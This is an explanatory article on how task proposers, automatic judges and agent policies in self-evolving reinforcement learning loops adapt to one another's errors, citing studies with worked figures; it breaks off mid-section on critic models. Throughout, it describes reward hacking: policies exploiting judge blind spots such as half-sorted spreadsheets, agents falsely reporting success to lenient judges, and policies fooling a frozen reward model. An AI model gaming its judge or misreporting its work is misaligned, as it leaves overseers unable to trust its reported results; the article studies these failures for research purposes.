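# Co-adaptation failures between task proposers, judges and policies in self-evolving agent training

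## How tasks, attempts and verdicts are automated, and how errors spread between them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by reading screenshots and responding with clicks, keystrokes and sometimes shell commands. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a numerical reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. Each attempt needs a task and a verdict on whether it worked, and in a growing number of systems other models supply both. One model invents tasks, the agent attempts them, an automatic judge issues verdicts, and training on those verdicts updates the agent before the cycle repeats. Papers often call agents trained in such a loop self-evolving.

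Terms vary between papers. The proposer is the model that writes training tasks, also called the challenger, questioner, conjecturer or task generator. The policy is the agent being trained, which many papers call the solver. The judge is whatever issues the verdict. It can be a prompted model, a trained reward model, an executable checker (a program that inspects files, settings or outputs), or a majority vote among the policy's own answers. Majority voting gives a self-consistency reward, which is based on agreement and not checked against the truth.

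The proposer, judge and policy each respond to what the others produce, so an error in one can become training material for the others. This can lead to a co-adaptation failure, in which the roles adapt to one another's errors and scores inside the loop hold or rise while the agent's real ability stalls or falls.

### One round with a spreadsheet

Suppose the proposer receives the documentation of a spreadsheet program and a workbook of sales by region. It writes an instruction to add a column with each region's share of total sales, sort the table by that column from largest to smallest, and save the file. It also writes an executable checker, a short script that opens the saved file and inspects the cells.

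The policy then attempts the task, perhaps in thirty steps. Suppose it enters the right shares but sorts only the new column, so that the percentages no longer match their regions, then saves the file and reports that the job is done. The attempt has failed, and a script that compares every region with its share rejects it, but a script that tests only for descending order accepts it. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, might also accept it, because the last screenshot shows a tidy column and the policy reported success. Accepting a failed attempt is a false positive, and rejecting a successful one is a false negative. If the judge regularly accepts half-sorted tables, they are one of its blind spots. The training algorithm receives the verdict as a 1 or a 0, and a 1 makes the policy more likely to sort only one column next time.

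*SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop pipeline of this type. Its proposer writes each task together with its checker. A second agent reviews both for ambiguity and faulty logic, and a third tries the task in a live desktop environment to see whether the goal is reachable and the checker scores it correctly. These two agents form a gate, which decides which proposed tasks may enter training. After a first phase of training, the pipeline takes in the policy's recorded attempts and its pass rate on each task. When the policy has failed a task, the pipeline looks for the first step that went wrong and turns the intermediate goals into easier tasks. It also chains similar tasks that the policy has completed, such as several on the same Excel sheet, into one longer instruction.

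An error can spread through that last step. If the checker had accepted the half-sorted table, the system would have recorded sorting as a skill the policy has and built harder tasks on it.

### Why developers automate both ends

A training item in mathematics can be just a problem and its answer, but a desktop item needs an instruction, a starting state of the machine and a reward function that all fit together. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *CUA-Gym* that writing one such item by hand takes hours of expert effort. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that desktop applications rarely show a clear sign that a task is complete, whereas games and robot simulators define success in machine-readable form. For phone agents, *GSAR* (2026) identifies manual labour as the obstacle to a diverse supply of tasks and environments.

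Human verdicts are no less expensive. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) required roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recorded attempts, or about 47 minutes each. Model judges are far cheaper, but the cost of using good ones still adds up. Judging the same set once with Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge tested, cost about $100. At that price, a million verdicts would cost nearly $100,000, and reinforcement learning runs can need millions.

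Training on automatically generated tasks can improve agents. Wang, Lu and colleagues produced 32,112 desktop and web tasks with executable checkers. After training on about a third of them, two models from the Qwen3.5 family rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a public benchmark of desktop tasks. Such a score is informative when the benchmark consists of held-out human tasks, meaning tasks that people wrote, that have trusted success checks, and that never enter training. The pipeline is also designed to guard against a shared error. One agent builds the starting state and a finished example, and a separate agent writes the reward function without seeing the first agent's scripts. Wang, Lu and colleagues explain that when one agent does both jobs, the reward tends to re-check how the example was produced instead of whether the task is complete.

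Every system trains the policy, but systems differ in whether they also train the proposer or the judge. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, prompt the proposer and the judge of their web agent without training either. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, train both the policy and the proposer on formal mathematics. A third model scores the proposed problems and is only prompted during the loop. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a variant that also trains the judge. It keeps training its reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% older data, because an old reward model may no longer suffice for the current policy. This is a form of judge refreshing, which means retraining, replacing or recalibrating the judge during training. A role's behavior can also change without training. For example, a proposer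 that reads the policy's latest attempts and pass rates will write different tasks as the policy changes.

### How a verdict becomes an update

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy attempts the same task several times, the judge scores each attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

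Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If the judge accepts two of eight attempts, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attempts produce no update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that when the judge accepts k of G attempts, the size of the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G, which is zero when k is 0 or G and largest when k is G/2.

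Such silent groups are common. If each attempt is accepted with probability p, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of silent groups at 44%. Developers therefore favour tasks of medium difficulty. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until its batch contains only tasks with mixed results. Lv and colleagues discard tasks whose initial pass rate falls outside a band such as 10% to 90%, then favour those near 50%. They do this because desktop sessions are long and a silent group yields no update from any of them.

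These calculations use only the judge's verdicts and do not check whether they are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including false positives. If all eight attempts at a spreadsheet task fail, a perfect judge rejects them all and the policy stays as it was. If the judge wrongly accepts one, that attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, the highest value possible in a group of eight. False positives therefore have the most weight on tasks the policy cannot yet do.

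### The judge's two error rates

The true success rate is the share of attempts that really complete the task, and the judged success rate is the share the judge accepts. Two numbers connect them. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Accepted attempts come from two sources:

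- successes that the judge recognises: true success × (1 − false negative rate)
- failures that it lets through: (1 − true success) × false positive rate

Adding the two and collecting terms gives

**judged success = false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate) × true success**

The first term is the score of a policy that never succeeds. The bracket is the share of a real improvement that shows up in the score. At 1 all of it shows up, and at 0 none does. Below 0, real improvement lowers the score, so training pushes the policy away from it. Gupta and Joshi give the same relation and add that GRPO removes the first term by subtracting the group mean, so the bracket alone scales the learning signal.

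Real judges sit well short of 1. Sun and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models on their human-labelled attempts, which cover web, phone and desktop tasks. Applying the formula to three of those models gives these figures:

| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Bracket | Judged success at 0% true | at 30% true | at 60% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.80 | 11% | 35% | 59% |
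| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 0.68 | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 0.46 | 54% | 68% | 81% |

With Qwen3-VL-30B as judge, a policy that cannot complete any of the tasks scores 54%. The judges in these tests are generally too lenient, and wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one when results are pooled across all judges. Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's written account of its own work, which affects their verdicts far more than the screenshots do.

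The formula is an accounting identity, so it always holds for any one batch of attempts. Using error rates from an earlier batch to interpret a later score requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an attempt succeeded, and they usually depend on more. On a subset of 284 difficult attempts, mostly ones that had divided the human annotators, Claude Opus 4.8's false positive rate rises from 11% to 30% and its bracket falls from 0.80 to 0.40. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the false positive rate reaches 98.5% and the bracket is practically zero. Sun and colleagues selected that subset for difficulty, so some decline was inevitable. Still, a judge's error rate depends on the tasks and attempts it evaluates, and both keep changing in a self-evolving loop.

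### Reward hacking and co-adaptation

As long as the bracket is positive, judged success can rise without a rise in true success only if at least one of the error rates changes. That can happen because the policy fails in new ways, the tasks change, or the judge changes.

The simplest form of reward hacking requires only the policy to change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that shifts a model toward outputs with high measured reward while the intended objective suffers. For example, a policy might make 100 attempts at sorting tasks, of which 30 succeed and 7 are half-sorts, and the judge accepts exactly those 37. Some rounds later, 20 of 100 attempts succeed and 48 are half-sorts. The unchanged judge accepts all 68, so judged success has risen from 37% to 68% while true success has fallen from 30% to 20%.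 The judge's false positive rate has risen from 10% to 60% because more of the policy's failures are now half-sorts, which the judge wrongly accepts.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when true success falls under a fixed judge that never rejects a correct attempt. Let p be the share of attempts that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, so that the true success rate is p(1 − q). In their idealized model of training, p never falls. True success falls whenever p times the growth of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth of p, meaning that the rising error rate among accepted attempts removes more correct ones than new acceptances add. One of the two forces behind the growth of q is proportional to q, so hacking can reinforce itself. The outcome depends heavily on whether the policy can find the judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi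 separate random errors, which offer nothing to learn, from errors tied to a feature of the response that a policy can learn to produce.

In co-adaptation, the tasks or the judge change along with the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues list mutual adjustment between judge and policy as a separate force, which often leaves both with the same blind spots. The judge's errors can also affect which tasks are chosen. Suppose nobody can complete a task, and Qwen3-VL-30B judges the attempts with its average false positive rate of 54%. The task would appear to have a 54% pass rate, so a sampler that favours rates near 50% would treat it as close to ideal. Lv and colleagues use such a sampler, but with executable checkers, so this example is a warning about pairing the sampler with an error-prone judge, not a finding about their system. If developers then retrain the judge on attempts labelled by its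 earlier verdicts, the training data will include these false positives.

Three failures recur in the literature. Proposers drift toward tasks that the judge grades leniently or inconsistently, because those tasks can produce the pass rates that the loop rewards. Policies exploit the judge's blind spots, learning to produce what it accepts instead of what the task requires. The curriculum collapses into tasks that are trivial, repeated, invalid or needlessly complicated.

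### The origin in asymmetric self-play

Proposers and policies were paired before language-model agents existed. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, in mazes, simple physics simulations and the game StarCraft. Alice acts for a while and stops, and Bob must then either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. Bob's reward falls with the time he takes, while Alice's rises with the time he needs beyond her own. This pushes her toward the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do. The program checks whether Bob succeeded by comparing states of the simulated world.

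Alice proposes a task by carrying it out, so any task Bob has to repeat is possible. Tasks that a language model proposes in words may be impossible, and they need a judge that can interpret them. Alice's curriculum still narrowed in this early work. In a simulation of a swimming worm, her tasks mostly taught Bob to move in one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that maximizing expected reward leads Alice to look for the single hardest task and doesn't reward her for covering the range of tasks that are hard for Bob.

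Bailey and colleagues, who trace their method to this paper, met a similar problem in formal mathematics, where the verdicts come from Lean, a program that checks proofs. Without the model that scores the quality of proposed problems, their proposer drifted into writing long, artificially complicated statements that did not help the policy. Leniency toward failed attempts does not explain either case, so a better judge alone would probably not prevent curriculum collapse.

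### Four views on prevention

Researchers disagree about which part of the loop to secure. Some would choose a strong judge at the start and keep it fixed, so that the policy trains against a stable standard. Others hold that the judge must be retrained as the agent improves, because a judge fitted to earlier attempts will misjudge later ones. A third group would focus on the gate, using it to keep out tasks that have unreliable verdicts or are too easy or too hard to be useful for training. A fourth group argues that a closed loop degrades regardless of its judge and gate, so it needs a steady supply of tasks and texts from outside.

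## The case for keeping a strong judge fixed

Developers who keep a strong judge fixed argue that checking an outcome is easier than producing it, so a judge can supervise a policy on tasks that the judge could not complete itself. They add that a moderate number of wrong verdicts slows learning without changing its direction. Freezing the judge also makes scores easier to interpret, because a rise in judged success cannot come from a change in the judge.

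### Checking a shopping cart and filling one

Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, the web-agent system of Zhou and colleagues, is an early statement of this view. In their example, a vision-language model can easily think of a plausible request for a shopping site, such as adding a certain product to the cart, and can tell from the final screenshot whether the product is there. The same model is much worse at navigating the site to find the product and add it.

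The proposer has to know what can be done on a site. For a famous site such as Amazon, the name alone was enough. For the self-hosted sites of WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, Zhou and colleagues also tried giving the proposer ten screenshots per site from human demonstrations. Without the screenshots, it proposed many map tasks that were too hard or impossible, such as looking up current film showtimes on OpenStreetMap, which does not list them. Adding the screenshots raised the trained agent's success on map tasks from 19.5% to 21.7% and made little difference on two simpler sites.

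In the main runs, the judge is Claude 3 Sonnet. It reads the task, the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer, and returns 0 or 1. The policy then learns to imitate every thought and action in the accepted attempts, and training ignores the rejected ones. Two other designs did worse. A judge that graded each step was too generous, and the policy ended up worse than it started. A judge that wrote a checking program for each task often invented the success criterion, such as a web address that does not exist, and most tasks became impossible to pass. The claim that checking is easier therefore held for final outcomes on these sites, but not for single steps or for writing checkers.

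Zhou and colleagues tested the result on human tasks that neither the proposer nor the policy had seen. A 7-billion-parameter policy, first trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's demonstrations, rose from 14.9% to 22.3% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, and from 18.0% to 24.6% on an easier version of WebArena. The WebArena gain is more reliable because programs check those tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet both supplied the training rewards and graded the WebVoyager attempts, so a policy that had learned to exploit its grading errors would also have scored well on WebVoyager. Human annotators who reviewed 200 attempts per model disagreed with Claude's grades on 8.6% of them, which limits how much of the gain could come from such errors.

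The best evidence for the asymmetry comes from a weaker judge. Qwen2-VL-7B completes only 7.5% of the easier WebArena tasks as an agent, yet when it served as both proposer and judge, the policy improved from 18.0% to 23.1%. The policy was already the better agent, so it cannot have improved simply by absorbing a stronger model's browsing skill.

### Withholding the agent's own account

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to desktops and phones, with GPT-4o as proposer and Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge. The judge sees every screenshot of an attempt but none of the agent's text, because a false report of success can mislead it. *ZeroGUI* also queries the judge four times per attempt and gives a reward only if all four verdicts are positive.

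If the four verdicts were independent, a failure that the judge accepts 30% of the time would pass all four votes less than 1% of the time, and a success that it accepts 90% of the time would pass only 66% of the time. The rule therefore reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In practice, one model judges the same screenshots four times, so its errors are correlated. Voting removes the errors that the judge makes only some of the time, but not those it makes consistently.

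To test these choices, Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of attempts by hand and trained a separate agent with each version of the judge. They used a subset of the OSWorld desktop benchmark that covers a browser, an email program and a video player. Converting their precision and recall figures into counts gives:

| What the judge receives | Successes missed, per 100 real successes | Failures accepted, per 100 real successes | Agent's success after training |
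|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 26 | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 38 | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four unanimous votes | 49 | 32 | 27.2% |

The agent does better as the judge misses more successes and accepts fewer failures, and Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. They suggest that the policy can learn what to do from a positive reward but gets less guidance from a negative one. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect, because the total number of errors also falls, from about 119 to 81 per 100 successes. The differences between successive agents are also small, at 1.6 points each.

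The gains on all of OSWorld are modest. UI-TARS-7B, an agent trained to operate graphical interfaces, went from 17.7% to 18.2% after training on generated tasks, which is within the spread between runs. It reached 20.2% after a second stage of training on the OSWorld test tasks, with rewards from the judge. The 20.2% measures adaptation to known tasks and is little evidence of performance on held-out ones.

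The small overall gain combines a larger gain on feasible tasks with a decline on impossible ones. Training on generated tasks raised success on feasible tasks from 11.3% to 14.7%. OSWorld also contains 30 tasks that are impossible by design, where the right response is to say so. The reported averages imply that the original agent correctly refused about 90% of these and the trained agent about 58%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the judge knows too little about particular programs to recognise an impossible request, and that false positives may have made the agent overconfident. The decline occurred even though they had added deliberately impossible tasks to the training set, and it was much steeper when they tested training without those tasks.

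### A judge that has to cite evidence

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents ACuRL, the fullest computer-use version of this approach, designed to adapt an agent to a particular program. The agent first explores the program and looks through documents collected from the web. GPT-5 uses these recordings to write 256 tasks per round. After each round, the tasks are adjusted according to the judge's pass rates. Tasks the agent has mastered get harder variants, tasks of medium difficulty get new scenarios, and GPT-5 breaks the hardest ones into smaller tasks. The judge stays fixed throughout, and its verdicts guide both the policy's training and the proposer's next tasks.

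CUAJudge, the judge in this system, runs on GPT-5-mini. It lists the task's key requirements, picks the screenshots relevant to them, and compares the state of the environment before and after the attempt. It must then cite specific screenshots and actions to support its verdict on each requirement. Its verdicts agreed with human judgments on 93.7% of 288 attempts sampled from training. People also examined 144 of the generated tasks and found 94% meaningful and executable.

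Over successive rounds the agents gained between 3 and 29 percentage points in the programs they trained on, as measured by the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers. UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress and from 10.8% to 28.0% in KAlgebra, a mathematics program, but only from 6.5% to 9.0% in the spreadsheet program Calc. The judge stayed fixed while the tasks changed between rounds, and the changing tasks contributed to the gains. When Xue and colleagues kept the first round's tasks throughout, with the same judge, success in Impress peaked at 34.2% and then fell to 32.6%.

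### Why errors might only slow learning

These systems improved with judges that made plenty of mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of why. They model GRPO on a single task whose attempts are either right or wrong, with a judge whose two error rates are fixed. Their central quantity is the share of right attempts that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Statisticians call it Youden's index, and it equals the bracket from the formula for judged success. The average advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by

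gap = bracket / standard deviation of the verdicts

The standard deviation is always positive, so the bracket alone determines the direction of learning. If w is the share of wrong attempts, then in the simplest version of the model

**rate of change of w = −(learning rate) × gap × w²(1 − w)²**

When the judge accepts right attempts more often than wrong ones, the bracket is above zero and w, the share of wrong attempts, shrinks toward zero. This happens however high w starts, provided the policy sometimes succeeds. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise in the judge then changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. With a bracket of 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. At exactly zero, the policy drifts. Below zero, the judge accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones, and w grows until every attempt fails.

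They tested the prediction on Python programming by training a 3-billion-parameter model on randomly corrupted verdicts. The untrained model solved 12.8% of validation problems on the first try. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with perfect verdicts, 18.6% with a bracket of 0.7, and 13.4% with a bracket of zero. With a bracket of −0.1 it fell to 0.2%, which fits the theory's prediction that learning reverses below zero. The claim that noisier runs with a positive bracket eventually catch up is less secure, since they were still well behind when training stopped. False positives did more harm than false negatives, which agrees with the result in *ZeroGUI*. With a bracket of 0.3, the model reached 14.6% when all the errors were false positives and 16.0% when all were false negatives.

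Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also worked with code and tested how much verifier noise is tolerable in practice. In their main experiment, they inverted every verdict in a group of attempts with probability p, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. Inverting a whole group flips the sign of each advantage, so the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one and still points in the right direction for any p below one half. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on short Python problems stayed within one point of its noise-free score at noise rates up to 20%. It lost about two points at 30% and much more from 40% on. The confidence intervals are wider than these differences. At 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

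Plesner and colleagues got more telling evidence about frozen judges when they replaced the unit tests with models that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy's validation score was 0.49 before training and peaked at 0.90 with real tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.87 and stayed there. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct answers, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. There was only one run per judge, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but it suggests why advocates of a fixed judge insist on a *strong* one.

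### Correcting the reward for known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, a developer can try to subtract their effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan derive the correction by applying the formula for judged success to a single attempt. Let v be the judge's verdict and s the real outcome, both 0 or 1. Then

average of v, given s = false positive rate + bracket × s

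Solving for s gives the corrected reward:

**corrected reward = (v − false positive rate) / bracket**

With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, the bracket is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. An accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.95/0.85 = 1.12, and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.85 = −0.06. The average reward is then 1 for real successes (0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06) and 0 for real failures.

The judge in the experiments, Qwen2-VL-7B, sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them, with labelled outcomes, to estimate the error rates for each system. They trained UI-TARS on the rest, together with tasks from three existing datasets. The success rates on three desktop benchmarks, with a separate agent for each operating system, were:

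| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected rewards beat raw verdicts by 5.1 points on average. A single agent trained across all three systems gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points from the correction.

It is unclear why the correction helps as much as it does. Because it uses one pair of error rates per system, it only shifts and rescales the reward, and every accepted attempt still earns more than every rejected one. GRPO's scaling within each group would cancel it completely. Sumyk and Kosovan instead use PPO, which compares rewards with a learned estimate of the expected reward and whose training can depend on the reward's scale. They acknowledge that such a change should not affect the average update. Some of the gain may therefore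 come from a reward scale better suited to training and not from removing the judge's errors. The formula also cannot identify which verdicts were wrong, so if the judge accepts every half-sorted table, each one earns 1.12.

### When real successes are rare

The judge in the example above, with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, would be slightly better than the best one that Sun and colleagues measured. Suppose it grades 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeds half the time. It accepts 450 successes and 25 failures, so about 95% of the accepted attempts are real successes. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time, the judge accepts 45 successes and 47 or 48 failures, and that share drops to about 49%. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second batch contains more failures and far fewer successes. Its overall accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.7%, because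 it grades failures more accurately than successes.

This happens with real agents. Xue and colleagues compared CUAJudge with OSWorld's own checkers on 1,444 recorded attempts by four agents. The first three columns of figures below are theirs or follow directly from theirs, and the last two can be worked out from them:

| Agent | Agreement | Accepted attempts that are real | Successes rejected | True success | Failures accepted |
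|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.4% | 42.1% | 50.0% | 9% | 7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 87.5% | 66.2% | 29.0% | 19% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 74.8% | 13.6% | 30% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 82.1% | 15.2% | 42% | 13% |

Agreement is highest for o3, where most of the accepted attempts are failures. An agreement figure near 90% is therefore poor evidence that a judge can train a weak agent, unless the agent's success rate is also reported.

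When true success is 5%, a policy that imitates accepted attempts, as in the system of Zhou and colleagues, would copy failures about half the time. Defenders of a fixed judge can fairly reply that the training set, at 49% successes, still has about ten times the success rate of the policy that produced it. If the policy learned to reproduce the accepted attempts exactly, which is an idealization, each round would multiply the odds of success by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and true success would rise from 5% to 49% and then to 94%.

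That calculation gives each failure the same 5% chance of acceptance in every round. Suppose instead that the judge has a blind spot. It always accepts half-sorted tables, which make up one in twenty failures, and rejects all other failures. Calibrating the judge before training would give the same error rates in both cases.

| Rounds of imitation | Random errors: true success | Random errors: judged success | Blind spot: true success | Blind spot: judged success |
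|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 49% | 46% | 49% | 95% |
| 2 | 94% | 85% | 46% | 95% |

With the blind spot, every failure left after the first round is a half-sorted table, so the judge's false positive rate rises from 5% to 100%. The judge accepts all half-sorted tables but only 90% of correct ones, so the bracket is now 0.90 − 1 = −0.1, below the threshold that Rad and colleagues found.

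### Do error rates measured once stay valid?

The noise experiments cannot settle this, because they hold the error rates constant by design. Plesner and colleagues say that their randomly redrawn errors do not model persistent blind spots. Rad and colleagues allow for drifting error rates in their equations but leave the effect on training to future work. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that their correction is limited because an improving agent reaches different screens, where the judge's errors may differ from those in the calibration set. They propose estimating the rates separately for each type of task or application. A developer can also repeat the calibration during training, but this requires more labels.

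The comparison of four agents by Xue and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect. CUAJudge accepts about 7% of o3's failures and 13% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because a stronger agent's failures come closer to success. It also rejects a far smaller share of Claude's successes, so the bracket rises from about 0.43 to 0.72. This suggests that a judge does not necessarily get worse at telling successes from failures as agents improve. However, none of the four agents was trained against CUAJudge, and such training would reward a policy for finding the judge's blind spots.

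Those who keep the judge fixed respond by measuring its accuracy during training. Xue and colleagues had people check CUAJudge's verdicts in each of three rounds. Of the attempts it accepted, 98.0% were real successes in the first round, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third, and its agreement with the human verdicts followed a similar pattern. They take this as a sign that the agents had not found shortcuts. This is the most direct evidence in favour of a frozen judge in computer use, and it rules out anything like the blind-spot column above for the sampled tasks as a whole, but it would not catch a slower change. Each round's sample was 96 attempts spread over six programs, which leaves a margin of roughly four to six points on the agreement figure, and a blind spot confined to one program could easily go unnoticed among 16 attempts.

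Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of persistent judge errors by training small models on 250 Python tasks in two ways. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, which accept the same wrong programs every time. The other used roughly a hundred additional tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but after 400 steps the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The false-positive rate held steady from the first steps, and the untrained models were already producing the same wrong programs. A check before training also predicted which tasks would leak the most reward, so a developer using a fixed judge can find many of its weak points beforehand.

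This result supports keeping the judge fixed, but Zhang notes that it comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and a few hundred training steps. A test suite is also harder to fool than a model that reads screenshots. Plesner and colleagues also kept their judge fixed, using a 4-billion-parameter model on the same kind of Python problem, and the policy trained on its verdicts got worse while the judge's scores for it rose. Similar collapses under a static reward model are the main argument for retraining the judge.

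## The case for retraining the judge as the agent improves

Developers who retrain the judge argue that any fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy changes. One cause is that the policy learns to exploit the judge's blind spots. The other is that, even without exploitation, an improving policy stops making its old mistakes and makes new ones that were absent from the judge's training data.

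*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot policies, describes the problem for failure detectors whose guarantees assume that new attempts resemble the ones used for calibration. Detection remains reliable if the policy is frozen but becomes less so when the policy is trained against the detector.

*ObsSpec* (2026) gives some idea of how fast a model can fall behind a changing policy, even when the policy isn't rewarded for fooling it. The paper trains a small model to predict what an agent's tool calls will return, which saves waiting time and doesn't affect the reward. It froze one copy after step 100 of the policy's training and kept updating another. The updated copy was 4.8 percentage points more accurate at step 200 and 9.1 points at step 500. It had also received more training, so the policy's drift may not explain the whole gap.

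### A frozen and an updated judge in mathematics

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared training a policy with a frozen judge against training it with a judge updated alongside the policy. The judge is a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a mathematics problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The policy was the same size as the judge and trained on 10,000 problems in both runs.

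With the frozen judge, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The policy had found answers that the judge scored highly whether or not they were correct. It finished at 29.7%, down from 54.6% before training. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.1%. A second policy, from the Llama family, also got worse with the frozen judge and better with the updated one.

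The new labels came from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. For each problem, the system picks one of the policy's current solutions that Math-Verify accepts. A language model then rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again if Math-Verify fails to reject the result. The judge trains on the pair by minimizing

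loss = −log σ(score of the correct solution − score of the wrong one)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the judge scores the correct solution further above the wrong one. The wrong solutions are all rewrites of correct ones, so the judge never trains on the failed attempts that actually fooled it. The updates prevented the collapse anyway.

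Math-Verify labels solutions conservatively. On a test set of 549 right and 549 wrong solutions, it accepted 345 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Its false negative rate was therefore 37% and its false positive rate 3%, which makes the bracket in the formula for judged success 0.60. The trained judge was clearly better by this measure. It was 89.4% accurate on the same test set, and because the set is evenly split, its bracket is twice the accuracy minus one, or about 0.79. Yet training with that judge frozen ruined the policy, while training with Math-Verify alone as the reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 57.6%. This is good evidence against choosing a judge by error rates measured before training.

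The result also weakens the practical case for updating the judge. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the policy averaged 58.0% with the updated judge and 57.5% with Math-Verify alone. A developer who has Math-Verify as the source of labels could therefore use it directly as the reward and lose about half a point.

The updated judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training, so testing on that benchmark would not have revealed what the updates did. They must have changed how the judge scored the policy's own solutions, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

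The frozen judge in *Cooper* may have failed because it was small and easy to fool, rather than because it was out of date. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong judge on medical and scientific questions. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the policy trained on it peaked at step 200. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%, and its policy was still improving at the last checkpoint, although the panel continued to reject some of the newly credited points. *Cooper* has no run with a larger frozen judge, which would have separated the two explanations.

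### Advice that goes out of date

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied an evaluator that writes advice instead of issuing verdicts. In ECHO, their system, the policy first attempts a task and the environment's own scoring program rates the attempt. A critic model reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate pieces of advice. The policy retries the task once with each, and the scoring program rates the retries. The critic's reward depends on how much its advice helped:

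critic's reward = ln((1 − first score + 0.1) / (1 − second score + 0.1))

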